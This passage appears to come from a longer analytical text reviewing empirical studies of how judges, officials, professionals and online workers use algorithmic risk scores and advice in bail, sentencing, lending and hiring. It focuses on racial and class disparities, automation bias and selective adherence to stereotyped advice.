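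The example shows only that Kentucky's cases could have differed like this even though there was no gap before June 2011. We don't know whether they did. The reasons judges gave for their overrides don't help much, since a judge could write "flight risk" because a defendant had a ticket out of the state or because the judge distrusted him.

Even if judges heard more worrying facts about Black defendants, those facts would justify harsher decisions only if they were true and predicted misconduct. In the mid-Atlantic city, the less accurate judges were reluctant to release people with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses predicted very little. If Kentucky judges relied on a similarly uninformative fact that was more common among Black defendants, their overrides would treat Black defendants worse than white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. This would count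 as bias in the sense used here, even if no judge intended it.

The telephone hearings make it harder to tell how race affected the decision. A judge on the phone couldn't see the defendant and would have had to learn or guess his race from what the officer said, a name or address, or an earlier case. The officer, who dealt with the defendant directly, might also have described Black and white defendants differently. In that case, the judge's overrides would pass on the officer's bias, and training judges would do little to reduce it.

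The score could also be biased, and comparing defendants with equal scores is fair only if those scores reflect the same risk for both groups. Several questions on the checklist depend on earlier arrests and convictions. If police arrested Black people more readily for the same behavior, a Black defendant with 8 points might pose less risk than a white defendant with 8 points. Treating them equally would then already be too harsh on the Black defendant, and the additional overrides would make the error worse. If the checklist instead understated the risk of some Black defendants, some of the overrides could have been corrections.

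### Estimating how similar the defendants really were

Data on how defendants behaved after release could help settle the question, but comparing average misconduct among the Black and white defendants whom judges released can mislead. If judges require more reassurance before they release a Black defendant, the released Black defendants should tend to be safer. But even if a judge applies the same standard to everyone, the white defendants released might be safer on average if more of the white defendants were very low risk to begin with.

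In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), a study of New York City, David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull addressed this problem. Like Angelova and colleagues, they used the results of lenient judges to estimate how Black and white defendants would behave on average if courts released them all. They then used those averages to estimate the gap in release rates between Black and white defendants who would have behaved equally well.

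Judges in New York released white defendants 6.6 percentage points more often than Black defendants whose cases came up in the same court and period. In one version of the analysis, the gap was still 5.0 points after the researchers accounted for differences in risk that the court records didn't capture. About 91% of the 268 judges had a gap in that direction.

So differences in risk explained only about a quarter of the New York gap, which is a reason to doubt that hidden facts about defendants usually account for racial gaps in bail decisions. The result doesn't show how much of Kentucky's gap they explain, because the courts, the defendants and the measured decision were all different there. The 5.0 points also don't measure how many New York judges were hostile to Black defendants, since a judge who relied on an uninformative fact that was more common among Black defendants would add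 to the figure too.

A similar analysis of House Bill 463 would need groups of Kentucky judges who received comparable defendants. It could then test whether Black defendants whose recommendations were overridden were more likely to misbehave than white defendants whose recommendations were followed. If the Black defendants were not more likely to misbehave, the overrides made the treatment of the two groups less equal without improving accuracy.

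## Experiments on bail and lending decisions

We can't tell from Kentucky's records whether judges set bail more often for Black defendants because of their race or because of something a pretrial officer told them. In an experiment, the researcher prepares the file, so she knows everything the decision-maker has seen. She can show a risk score to only half of the participants, or give everyone the same file except for the defendant's job. If she takes the cases from old records, she also knows how each one turned out.

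Few experiments have all of these advantages, and many use volunteers whose decisions don't affect real people. But they can show how people respond to a score more precisely than court records can.

### Estimating risk with and without a score

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real felony defendants and estimated the chance that each would commit misconduct if released, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The profiles gave the defendant's age, race, gender, type of offense, and any previous arrests, convictions, and missed court dates. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw a risk score.

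The score came from a model that Green and Chen trained on records of defendants from 40 large American counties. It used the facts in the profile except race and gender, and it was about as accurate as the tools that courts use. Green and Chen included only defendants whom courts had released before trial, so they knew how each one behaved. This avoided the selective labels problem, but it also left out everyone a judge had jailed, so the experiment doesn't show how people would assess the defendants judges considered most dangerous.

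Participants received $2 plus up to 8 cents for each estimate. If $p$ is the estimate and $y$ is 1 for a defendant who committed misconduct and 0 for one who did not, the share of the 8 cents they earned was

$$1 - (p - y)^2$$

Someone who estimated a 30% risk earned 91% of the bonus if the defendant behaved and 51% if not. With this formula, participants earn the most on average by giving their honest estimate.

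Participants averaged 0.756 without the score and 0.786 with it, while the score alone would have averaged 0.807. Of those who saw the score, 24% outperformed it over their 25 cases and 64% did worse. The few participants who said they had followed the score completely did better on average than those who had combined it with their own judgment.

This experiment is weaker evidence against overrides than it looks. Apart from race and gender, the profiles contained nothing that the model had not already used, so participants had almost no private information and no unusual facts that would justify departing from the model's prediction. The experiment shows that laypeople combine recorded facts less well than a model does and don't defer to the model enough to make up for it. It can't show how well an official would do with information that the model lacked.

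Participants also judged their own performance poorly. The more confident they were, the worse they tended to do, and their ratings of the score's accuracy had no clear relation to how accurate it had been on their cases. But nobody told them how any case turned out, so they had little basis for these judgments.

### Measuring disparate interactions

Green and Chen then asked whether the score affected estimates equally for Black and white defendants. For each defendant, let $c$ be the average estimate of participants who didn't see the score, $t$ the average estimate of those who did, and $r$ the score itself. The influence of the score is

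$$I = \frac{t - c}{r - c}$$

An influence of 0 means participants ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it on average. The overall average was 0.61, so seeing the score moved participants about three-fifths of the way toward it.

Suppose there are two defendants, Marcus, who is Black, and Paul, who is white. Participants who don't see a score put both at 30% on average, and the model puts both at 40%. Participants who see the score put Marcus at 36.8% and Paul at 35.4%. The score's influence is 6.8/10 = 0.68 for Marcus and 5.4/10 = 0.54 for Paul.

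Green and Chen found that when the risk score was higher than participants' own estimates, it influenced them more, on average, if the defendant was Black than if the defendant was white. When the score was lower, its influence was almost the same for both groups. Green and Chen call this a disparate interaction, meaning that people respond differently to a score depending on the race of the person scored.

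The difference is small in practice, at 1.4 percentage points of estimated risk in the example. Among all defendants whose scores were higher than people's own estimates, seeing the score raised the average estimate by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a gap that could be due to chance. A separate analysis that counted each participant's estimate individually found stronger evidence of a difference of about the same size.

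Green and Chen randomized only which participants saw the score. They did not change a defendant's race while keeping the rest of the profile the same, so the Black and white defendants were different people with different records. Race still mattered when they accounted for those records statistically, but this evidence is less convincing than a test that showed participants the same profile with a different race.

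Green and Chen also measured how often participants departed from the score they saw. Participants went above it for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants, and below it for 29% of Black defendants and 37% of white defendants. On this measure, race had no clear effect once the researchers accounted for the rest of the profile. Participants tended to go above the score for defendants who were young, had a violent charge or had a longer criminal record. Black defendants had longer records on average, but the score already reflected those records.

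Federal probation officers made a similar mistake with drug problems. Someone who counts a conviction twice can create a racial disparity without paying any attention to race, so telling them to ignore race wouldn't fix it.

### Different ways of showing the score

Later in 2019, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* tested whether people would use risk scores better if the scores were presented differently. In the experiments, 1,156 online workers estimated the chance of misconduct by released defendants, and 732 estimated the chance that borrowers would fail to repay a loan. The loans came from Lending Club, an online lender that published its records. Each participant assessed 40 people, again for $2 plus a bonus of up to $2 for accuracy.

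The researchers randomly assigned participants to six versions of the task. The table shows how much of the gap between unaided people and the model each version closed.

| What participants saw | Gap closed, bail | Gap closed, loans |
|---|---|---|
| Profile only | 0% | 0% |
| Profile and score | 46% | 68% |
| Score already filled in as the answer | no clear difference from profile and score | no clear difference from profile and score |
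| Score with the main reasons for it | no clear difference from profile and score | no clear difference from profile and score |
| Profile first, then the score and a chance to revise | 60% | 82% |
| Score, then the true outcome after each answer | 1% | 33% |

Asking people for their own estimate before showing them the score worked best. Even the estimates they made before seeing a case's score were better than those of people who never saw any scores, so part of the benefit probably came from learning from the scores in earlier cases.

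Explaining the score with a short list of the facts that had pushed it up or down didn't help, although Green and Chen had hoped it would stop people from counting the same fact twice. A language model could write a fuller account of each case, but this experiment gives no evidence on whether that would make people more accurate or only more willing to agree with the score.

The poor result for feedback is more surprising, since people in Lin and colleagues' experiment had fallen further behind algorithms when they got no feedback. In Green and Chen's bail task, 43% of participants in the feedback version matched the score on the first case, but only about 26% did so on later ones. Many began answering 0% or 100%, as if a good estimate had to match what happened. Such answers earn less on average under the payment formula. For a defendant with a 30% chance of misconduct, answering 30% earns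 0.79 on average, while answering 0% earns 0.70.

So feedback on single cases can mislead people about what a probability means. An official might learn more from hearing how 50 of her past overrides turned out, though Green and Chen didn't test this. That kind of feedback is closer to the record-keeping Meehl proposed.

The payment formula also affects how well the results apply to judges. About 32% of the defendants in this experiment committed misconduct and 26% of the borrowers defaulted. A participant who answered 30% for every profile would have averaged about 0.78 on bail and 0.81 on loans. The participants who saw the profile and the score averaged 0.77 and 0.80. Some of their errors must therefore have come from assigning the wrong probabilities, which matters less to a judge who only has to decide whom to release.

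Green and Chen also wanted people to rely on the score more when it was more accurate. Each task had five versions that showed a score, and they found this in only one of the ten, the loan version with explanations. In three of the bail versions, people relied on the score less when it was more accurate. These results support Green's doubts about human oversight, but the test is very hard to pass. If a model has already made good use of the facts in a profile, a person who sees the same facts usually can't tell which predictions will be wrong.

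Disparate interactions appeared again. When participants saw only the profile and score, and the score was higher than unaided estimates, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. This gap of 0.38 is much larger than the 0.14 in the earlier experiment. The influence measure divides by the distance between the score and the unaided estimates, so when that distance is small, minor changes in the estimates can greatly change the result.

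The other measure changed less between the experiments. Relative to the score, participants' estimates were 2.3 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, compared with 2.6 points in the earlier experiment. When participants made their own estimate first, the difference fell to 0.6 points, which is small enough to be due to chance. Making their own estimate first also made participants more accurate.

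### Whether scores make people more cautious

An official who estimates risk more accurately can still make worse decisions if the score leads her to give risk too much weight. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this with 2,140 online workers. Some considered bail cases, where they had to weigh the risk of misconduct against the defendant's liberty. Others considered government home-improvement loans, which are meant to help people on low incomes who can't get affordable bank credit.

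A score can change a decision by changing either how risky an applicant seems or how much risk the decision-maker will accept. Asking participants about risk just before they decided would have made all of them think about it, whether or not they saw a score. Green and Chen therefore had a quarter of the participants estimate risk and the other three-quarters make decisions about the same people. Within each group, some saw the score and some did not. They used the first group's average estimate for each person as a measure of how risky that person would have seemed to the second group.

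Everyone received $3, and those who estimated risk could earn up to $1 more for accuracy. The decision-makers got no bonus because their task had no single right answer.

In the loan task, seeing the score reduced the average estimate of risk from 38.5% to 24.3%. But people rejected 22.1% of applicants without the score and 23.1% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. They were less tolerant of risk when they saw the score. At an estimated risk of 30%, an applicant had about a 9% chance of rejection without the score and 19% with it. Green and Chen calculate that the rejection rate would have fallen to about 15% if the score had changed only people's estimates.

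They conclude that the score made participants more averse to risk. But participants may not have thought in percentages when they made decisions. If people turn down roughly the worst fifth of applicants, whatever numbers they would put on the risk, a score that taught them to use lower numbers would change their estimates but not their rejection rate. They would then appear more averse to risk without being any more cautious. On either explanation, better estimates did not lead to better decisions. The share of loan decisions that matched what the borrower later did fell slightly, from 72.2% to 70.5%.

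In the bail task, the score made decisions depend more on risk. Defendants with an estimated risk of 30% became about 6 percentage points less likely to be detained, and those at 60% became about 9 points more likely. Green and Chen cite an experiment with 83 law students in which a score similarly led to longer sentences for a high-risk defendant and shorter ones for a low-risk defendant.

This change could partly reflect how the researchers measured risk. Without a score, people probably disagree more about how dangerous a defendant is, so one group's average estimate predicts less accurately what someone in another group thinks. Decisions would then seem less closely tied to risk than they were.

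The average detention rate fell from 44.5% to 42.1%. In Green and Chen's simulations, the change in how people weighed risk lowered detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the racial gap by 1.9 points. Because detention fell for both groups, whether the wider gap makes the score harmful depends on how much one cares about the gap compared with the number of people in jail.

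### Judges sentencing a richer or poorer defendant

In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan gave each of 340 judges with sentencing experience one of four versions of a written case and asked for a sentence of probation, jail or prison. The versions differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the file included a risk assessment.

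Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* summarizes the case given to the judges. The defendant had a drug conviction, and either probation or incarceration would have been reasonable. The poorer version of the defendant was a casual construction laborer who had dropped out of high school, and the richer version was a computer technician with a degree. When the judges saw a risk assessment, it was the same for both versions.

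| | Poorer defendant | Richer defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison, no risk assessment | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| Chance of jail or prison, with risk assessment | 61.2% | 44.4% |

Judges were harsher toward the richer man when they had no assessment, but harsher toward the poorer man when they had one. The average of the two men's incarceration rates stayed at about 53%, so the assessment would have appeared to have no effect in a study that measured only the overall rate.

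Skeem and colleagues think this happened because poverty affects blame and risk in opposite ways. A judge considering blame may see a hard life as a partial excuse for a drug crime, while a judge considering future crime may see it as a sign that the man will offend again. Seeing the assessment may have shifted judges' attention from blame to future crime. This is plausible, but the judges' sentences alone can't confirm it.

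If the explanation is right, the judges thought the poorer man was more dangerous than the other man with the same score because he was poor. If the tool already includes education or employment, that would be another case of double counting.

Each version had only about 85 judges, so the size of the reversal is quite uncertain. The researchers deliberately chose a borderline case because that is where judges are most easily swayed by things that shouldn't matter. They warn that the effect is probably weaker in a real courtroom, where judges know much more about the defendant, and may not extend to other crimes or to low-risk defendants. Since the defendant was invented, nobody can say which of the sentences was more accurate.

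### Professionals with fair and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination in hiring and lending (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

First, 528 ordinary people acted as applicants. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work. They also received an experimental loan, which tripled, and chose how much of the money to pay back. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. They earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more of the loan.

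A third of the professionals decided without advice. Another third saw grades from an algorithm the researchers called fair, which used age, education, income and an interview score. The rest saw grades from a generic algorithm that also used gender and nationality and favored men and Germans. The researchers told participants which algorithm they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

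Even when the algorithm strongly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair algorithm than the discriminatory one. They also did not rate the fair algorithm as fairer, although the researchers had told them how it worked.

Advice didn't improve their results either. Bankers recovered 109 points on an average loan of 100 without advice, 110 with the generic algorithm and 107 with the fair one. If they had always followed the advice, they would have recovered 120 with the generic algorithm and 115 with the fair one. The pattern for hiring was similar. Professionals without advice did about as well as random choice.

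These figures probably exaggerate how useful such advice would be in practice, because the researchers trained the algorithms on the same 528 applicants whom the professionals were choosing between. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference paper on the study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, acknowledges that they had no separate test set and may have overestimated how well the algorithms would work on new people. The professionals in the experiment did lose money by ignoring the advice, but a bank's advice about new applicants would be less reliable.

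The professionals followed the advice only weakly, but it still changed whom they chose. Without advice, they favored women and Germans overall. The generic algorithm increased the bias against Italians, especially among Italian professionals, who had shown no such bias on their own. It also moved choices toward men. The conference paper describes the result as discrimination against women, while one part of the full report says only that discrimination against men decreased, so it is unclear how far past equality the choices went.

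The fair algorithm removed the overall preference for women but not German professionals' bias against Italians. The researchers had asked participants before the task what kinds of applicants they preferred, and those preferences affected choices about as much with either algorithm as with none. The discriminatory algorithm also influenced participants' choices, even though they were free to reject its recommendations.

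In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they could judge individual circumstances better than an algorithm, particularly when interviewing someone. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. An employer that wants its staff to correct discriminatory advice may have to say so explicitly.

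### Whether online workers are a good guide to judges

Green and Chen acknowledge that their participants were not judges or loan officers. In *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a 2020 summary of their first two studies, they write that such experiments are "no substitute" for studying decisions in real settings. In the 2021 paper, they argue that the results are still informative, because judges show many of the same mental and racial biases as other people, and some research finds that financial professionals are even more averse to losses than laypeople.

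The experiments with professionals partly support this. Like the online workers, the judges in Skeem and colleagues' study responded differently to the same risk information depending on whom it described, but their responses varied with wealth rather than race. The Joint Research Centre's professionals also would have done better by following the advice. Albright's finding that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants is consistent with these results, but that study was not an experiment and could not control what the judges knew.

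Professionals may benefit less from a score than laypeople do. Seeing a score made online workers more accurate, but not the European professionals or the judge in the Dane County trial. However, the tasks were very different. A banker's experience may be of little use for guessing how much money a stranger will return in a game, and online workers knew so little about defendants that almost any sensible number would have helped them.

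The bigger difference may be that online workers pay attention to the score. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study based on interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania, reports that judges overwhelmingly ignore the state's sentencing risk tool, which they called "useless" and "a waste of time". If a judge never looks at a score, it can't affect her decisions about Black and white defendants differently. So an average influence of 0.61 among online workers probably overstates how much scores affect judges like these.

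But interviews can mislead too. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who said they had relied on the algorithm were no more likely to have followed it than those who said they hadn't. Skeem and colleagues suggest that a score could influence a judge even if she explicitly rejects it. If so, some judges who call a tool useless may still treat a defendant more harshly after seeing a high score.

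## Selective adherence to advice that fits a stereotype

The online workers in Green and Chen's experiments gave a high score more weight when the defendant was Black, possibly because it matched what they already expected of Black defendants. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, use the term "selective adherence" for people's tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype of the person it concerns.

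If officials are more likely to follow advice that fits a stereotype, human review would miss the errors people most want it to catch. When an algorithm wrongly rated minority applicants as risky, reviewers would accept the ratings because they looked right. But the direct evidence is weak. Only one of the three experiments Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran in the Netherlands points toward selective adherence. Two later studies of police officers and psychologists seem to support it but tested something else.

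### What each tendency predicts

Suppose Jansen, from the ethnic majority, and El Idrissi, from an ethnic minority, are both good teachers, but an algorithm wrongly gives them low scores. Each teacher's file also contains a written evaluation showing that the score is wrong. A hundred officials review each file and decide whether to follow the score and dismiss the teacher or to override the score.

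| Officials' tendency | Override Jansen's low score | Override El Idrissi's low score |
|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 90 | 90 |
| Automation bias | 20 | 20 |
| General distrust of algorithms | 90 | 90 |
| Selective adherence | 80 | 50 |

Officials with automation bias miss most of the errors, but equally often for both teachers. Distrustful officials catch most of the errors, as careful reviewers do. The two groups differ only when the algorithm's score is correct, because distrustful officials override it and careful reviewers accept it.

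Selective adherence produces a gap in how officials treat the two teachers' scores. The gap should reverse if the algorithm errs in a teacher's favor. Officials who hold the stereotype should then accept an undeserved high score for Jansen and question the same score for El Idrissi.

A gap alone doesn't prove selective adherence, because officials who are simply prejudiced might let El Idrissi go more often without seeing any score. We need to know what they would have done without it. Say that 10 of the 100 officials would have let Jansen go anyway, and 20 would have let El Idrissi go. With the low scores, the numbers rise to 20 and 50. The score has added 10 dismissals for Jansen and 30 for El Idrissi, and selective adherence is the difference:

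$$(50 - 20) - (20 - 10) = 20$$

If the numbers had risen to only 20 and 30, the score would have added 10 for each teacher. The officials would be prejudiced, but they would not be using the score selectively.

### The Dutch teacher experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked participants to decide which teacher a school should let go. The files included a predictive score and a written evaluation. One teacher had a low score but a more favorable written evaluation, so participants who let this teacher go were following the score despite evidence against it.

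The first study, with 605 participants, tested for automation bias. Some participants learned that the score came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people defer more to algorithms than to human experts, they should let the low-scored teacher go more often when the score comes from an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no clear difference.

The second study repeated this test with 904 participants and also gave the low-scored teacher either a typically Dutch surname or one typical of Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The table shows how often participants let that teacher go.

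| Source of the score | Moroccan-Dutch surname | Dutch surname | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 11.6% | 10.6% | 1.0 points |
| Human expert | 12.9% | 6.2% | 6.7 points |
| Both together | 12.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 points |

About nine in ten participants kept the low-scored teacher, whether the score came from an algorithm or an expert. That high rate is stronger evidence against automation bias than the comparison between the two sources. People who trusted all advice too much would also treat the two sources alike, but they would have let the teacher go much more often.

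The combined gap for selective adherence is in the predicted direction, with the odds of dismissal 1.50 times as high for the teacher with the Moroccan-Dutch surname. If about 450 people saw each surname, the gap amounts to about 17 decisions.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's claim that this gap was more than chance depends on the choice of test. If surnames made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear 8.3% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Counting only gaps in the predicted direction (a one-sided test) halves the figure to about 4.2%, which is below it. A one-sided test is defensible when theory predicts the direction, as it did here, but the result is still borderline, and the data are compatible with an odds ratio from about 0.95 to 2.4.

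The study gives very little direct evidence that people follow algorithms selectively. Nearly all of the gap came from participants who thought a human expert had produced the score. Among those who saw an algorithm's score, the gap was one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant either, so we can't conclude that people use algorithms' scores more fairly than experts' scores.

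In a public summary, VU Amsterdam, Busuioc's university, is more confident. It reports "evidence of selective adherence to algorithms" and says that people deferred more when predictions matched common stereotypes. That fairly describes the hypothesis and, if one accepts the one-sided test, the second study's combined result. It doesn't fit the figures for algorithmic advice alone.

Everyone in the second study also received a score from one source or the other. Without a group that saw no score, the study can't separate selective adherence from ordinary discrimination against a teacher with a Moroccan-Dutch name.

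### Why civil servants showed the reverse

The third study used the same design with 1,345 civil servants, who are closer to the decision-makers the theory is meant to explain. As before, participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the human expert. But the surname gap reversed, and they were less likely to follow the low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-Dutch surname.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the timing of this study may explain the result. They ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, when civil servants had just seen what could happen when officials acted on a discriminatory algorithm. The civil servants may therefore have taken care not to do the same to a Moroccan-Dutch teacher.

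This explanation is plausible, and it accounts for why the gap reversed instead of just disappearing. But the researchers offered it after seeing the result, and the third study differed from the second in its participants as well as its timing. Civil servants might have responded differently from the earlier participants in any year, perhaps because of their training or because they were more likely to guess what the surname was for. Researchers could test the explanation by running the experiment on civil servants in a country that had no such scandal, or by comparing civil servants who had followed the news closely with those who hadn't.

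The other possibility is that there was little effect to explain. With the usual two-sided test, a study would need about 2,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between 8.6% and 12.3%. With 904, the chance was slightly under 50%. When studies are this small relative to the effect, some will find a gap by luck, and others will miss a real one or even find the reverse.

Instability seems the safer explanation for now, because it doesn't require a separate explanation of what civil servants were thinking. Stereotypes may still affect how officials use advice. The scandal may be an example, but the investigators already treated foreign nationality as suspicious, so we can't tell how much the algorithm's advice added.

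### Police officers and advice that matches their experience

Researchers often cite a Dutch police experiment alongside the teacher studies. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), gave 124 police officers up to three short scenarios: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, the officer had to help close off the area by going to one of two locations. A mock AI system, modeled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape route and recommended a location.

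The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which location most would consider right. For example, people who rob cash machines usually flee by highway in fast cars, so the location near the highway matched professional judgment. The system randomly recommended either that location or the other one, and it was also random whether it gave a short reason or none.

Officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

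| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice against professional judgment | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Advice matching professional judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Selten and colleagues estimate that officers trusted advice about 0.38 points more when it matched their own judgment. Explanations made no clear difference to trust. Officers' average trust was still well above the midpoint of the scale when the advice went against their judgment, so the researchers overstate their result when they conclude that officers trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

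The effect on what officers did is also likely to be small. Each extra point of trust in a recommendation was associated with about 28% higher odds of following it, so an extra 0.38 points would raise the odds by about 10%. If 60% of officers would otherwise follow the advice, the extra trust would raise that to about 62%.

The trust result is also in some doubt. Among officers who got no explanation, those who received matching advice also trusted technology in general more, by up to 0.6 points on a similar scale. Selten and colleagues think this difference had little effect on the findings, and suggest that seeing matching advice may itself have raised officers' general trust. They could be right, but the difference may be larger than the effect they report.

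Testing whether the system changed officers' decisions requires a comparison group that receives no advice, because officers can agree with the system without being influenced by it. If 70% of officers would go to the highway without any advice, then 70% will agree with a system that recommends the highway and 30% with one that recommends the other location, even if nobody reads the recommendation. The researchers included a group without advice but left it out of the analysis because it wasn't suited to testing their preregistered hypotheses.

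### Why agreement is not a stereotype

Even if officers do trust matching advice more, they may be right to. Suppose an officer picks the correct one of two locations 70% of the time, the system also picks it 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right in 49% of cases and both are wrong in 9%. When they agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.49}{0.49 + 0.09} \approx 84\%$$

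When an officer and the system disagree, each is equally likely to be right. An officer who trusts the system more when it agrees with her is sensibly treating it as a second opinion.

This reasoning fails if the officer and the system make the same mistakes. A system trained on records of where officers caught offenders would tend to recommend the places where officers already look. Its agreement with an officer would then add little information, and the officer would be wrong to feel more certain because of it.

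A stereotype is a belief about a group of people, whereas the judgment in the cash-machine scenario was about how a type of crime usually ends. Selten and colleagues did not vary the suspect's ethnicity, so their study can't show whether officers accept predictions more readily for one group than for another. Professional judgment can include stereotypes. For example, an officer might expect suspects from a certain background to flee to a certain neighborhood, and attribute that expectation to experience. To test whether stereotypes affect which recommendations officers accept, a researcher would have to vary the suspect's background while keeping the crime, the map and the recommendation the same.

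Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, showed descriptions of patients to mental health professionals and to psychology students who knew how to assess patients. A mock AI system then recommended what care each patient needed and how urgently. Participants trusted and accepted the recommendation more when it agreed with their own first diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were especially skeptical when it didn't.

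Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes, is one explanation for this. Another is that experts have good reason to doubt a system that contradicts them. Which explanation is right depends on how often the experts' diagnoses were correct, and self-reported expertise is a poor measure of that. Bashkirova and Krpan measured agreement with a diagnosis, so we can't tell from their result whether a psychologist would accept the same advice more readily for a patient from one ethnic group than another.

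In the police and psychologist studies, neither group accepted whatever the system recommended, which fits the teacher experiments. Selten and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in fields such as aviation, where people have long worked with highly reliable systems. Officials may be more skeptical of an algorithm when it is new to them than after it has been right many times.

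### A test with four racial groups

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), an American study, is the largest recent experiment on racially biased advice. In it, 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations, half well paid, such as construction manager, and half badly paid, such as housekeeper. Participants received some advice that fitted racial stereotypes about status and some that contradicted them, so the design can test selective adherence directly.

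In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for interview. Two qualified candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was clearly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. The résumés signaled race through names and membership in student and cultural associations. All the candidates were men.

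Participants first chose candidates without advice, then saw recommendations from a simulated AI system in three further rounds. One set of recommendations treated white and non-white candidates equally, one was moderately biased, and one recommended every qualified candidate from one group and nobody from the other. Recommending only white candidates fitted the stereotype for a well-paid job, and recommending only non-white candidates fitted it for a badly paid job.

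Without advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. The table shows how often they favored the recommended group when the advice was completely one-sided.

| | Advice fits the stereotype | Advice contradicts the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Well-paid jobs | 90% | 91% |
| Badly paid jobs | 86% | 85% |

The two columns are almost identical, whereas selective adherence would make the figures in the left-hand column higher. The result was the same for moderately biased advice for well-paid jobs, where participants favored the recommended group 75% of the time whether or not the advice fitted the stereotype.

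Wilson and colleagues also measured participants' stereotypes. An implicit association test recorded how quickly each person paired racial groups with high or low status, and a questionnaire asked about their beliefs directly. On average, participants associated white people with higher status. But in an exploratory analysis, people with stronger associations or beliefs did not respond differently to the advice. If people were adhering selectively, this group should have been the most likely to follow advice that fitted the stereotype.

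These participants followed advice far more than the Dutch ones did, but this may not be automation bias, because the qualified candidates were about equally good and nothing in their files contradicted the recommendation. Someone with four minutes and no strong preference might reasonably accept two recommended candidates and add a third, which gives the recommended group a majority. The Dutch participants had a written evaluation that conflicted with the score, and most went against the score. People may follow advice only when they have nothing else to go on.

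Reviewers who follow biased advice whichever group it favors still could not be relied on to prevent discrimination. Participants with no racial preference of their own discriminated because the system did. If reviewers behave this way, an agency should concentrate on removing the bias from the algorithm, since choosing reviewers with fewer stereotypes would help much less.

The experiment has weaknesses. Participants chose the unqualified candidate in 15% of rounds, which suggests that some weren't reading carefully. The researchers excluded those rounds and others affected by an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526 of the original 2,300 rounds. The participants were online workers with nothing at stake, and many had little or no experience of hiring.

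Gaudeul and colleagues studied European bankers and human resources staff, who did have relevant experience. The participants' own preferences affected their choices about as much with an algorithm as without one. If they had followed the algorithm's advice selectively, their preferences should have had a larger effect when they used it.

Yet according to the conference paper's conclusion, professionals followed the discriminatory algorithm more often when its preferences matched their own. Both statements can be true, because a banker who favors Germans will agree more often with an algorithm that favors Germans even if she never looks at its grades. As with the police officers and the highway, this agreement doesn't show that the advice influenced her. The comparison with professionals who had no advice is the better test, and it shows no sign of selective adherence.

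### Whether accountability would help

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc have also proposed a remedy, which is to tell decision-makers beforehand that they will have to justify their decisions. Psychologists have found that people often think more carefully when they know this. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a replication of their earlier experiment. This time, they give the warning to some participants, chosen at random. If the remedy works, the surname gap should be smaller among those participants than among the rest. The conference abstract reports no results.

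Such a test needs a very large sample. If the true gap is 3.7 points, as in the second teacher study, and accountability removes it completely, researchers would need more than 8,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That is about four times as many as they would need to detect the gap itself, because they have to estimate two gaps and compare them. If a smaller study found no benefit, that would be weak evidence that accountability doesn't help.

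Wilson and colleagues found a hint that a different intervention might help. Some of their participants took the implicit association test before screening résumés, as employees sometimes do in unconscious bias training. They chose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job about 13 percentage points more often than participants who took the test afterward. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The effect also didn't clearly depend on the advice people saw, so the test may have changed whom they preferred without making them better at resisting biased advice.

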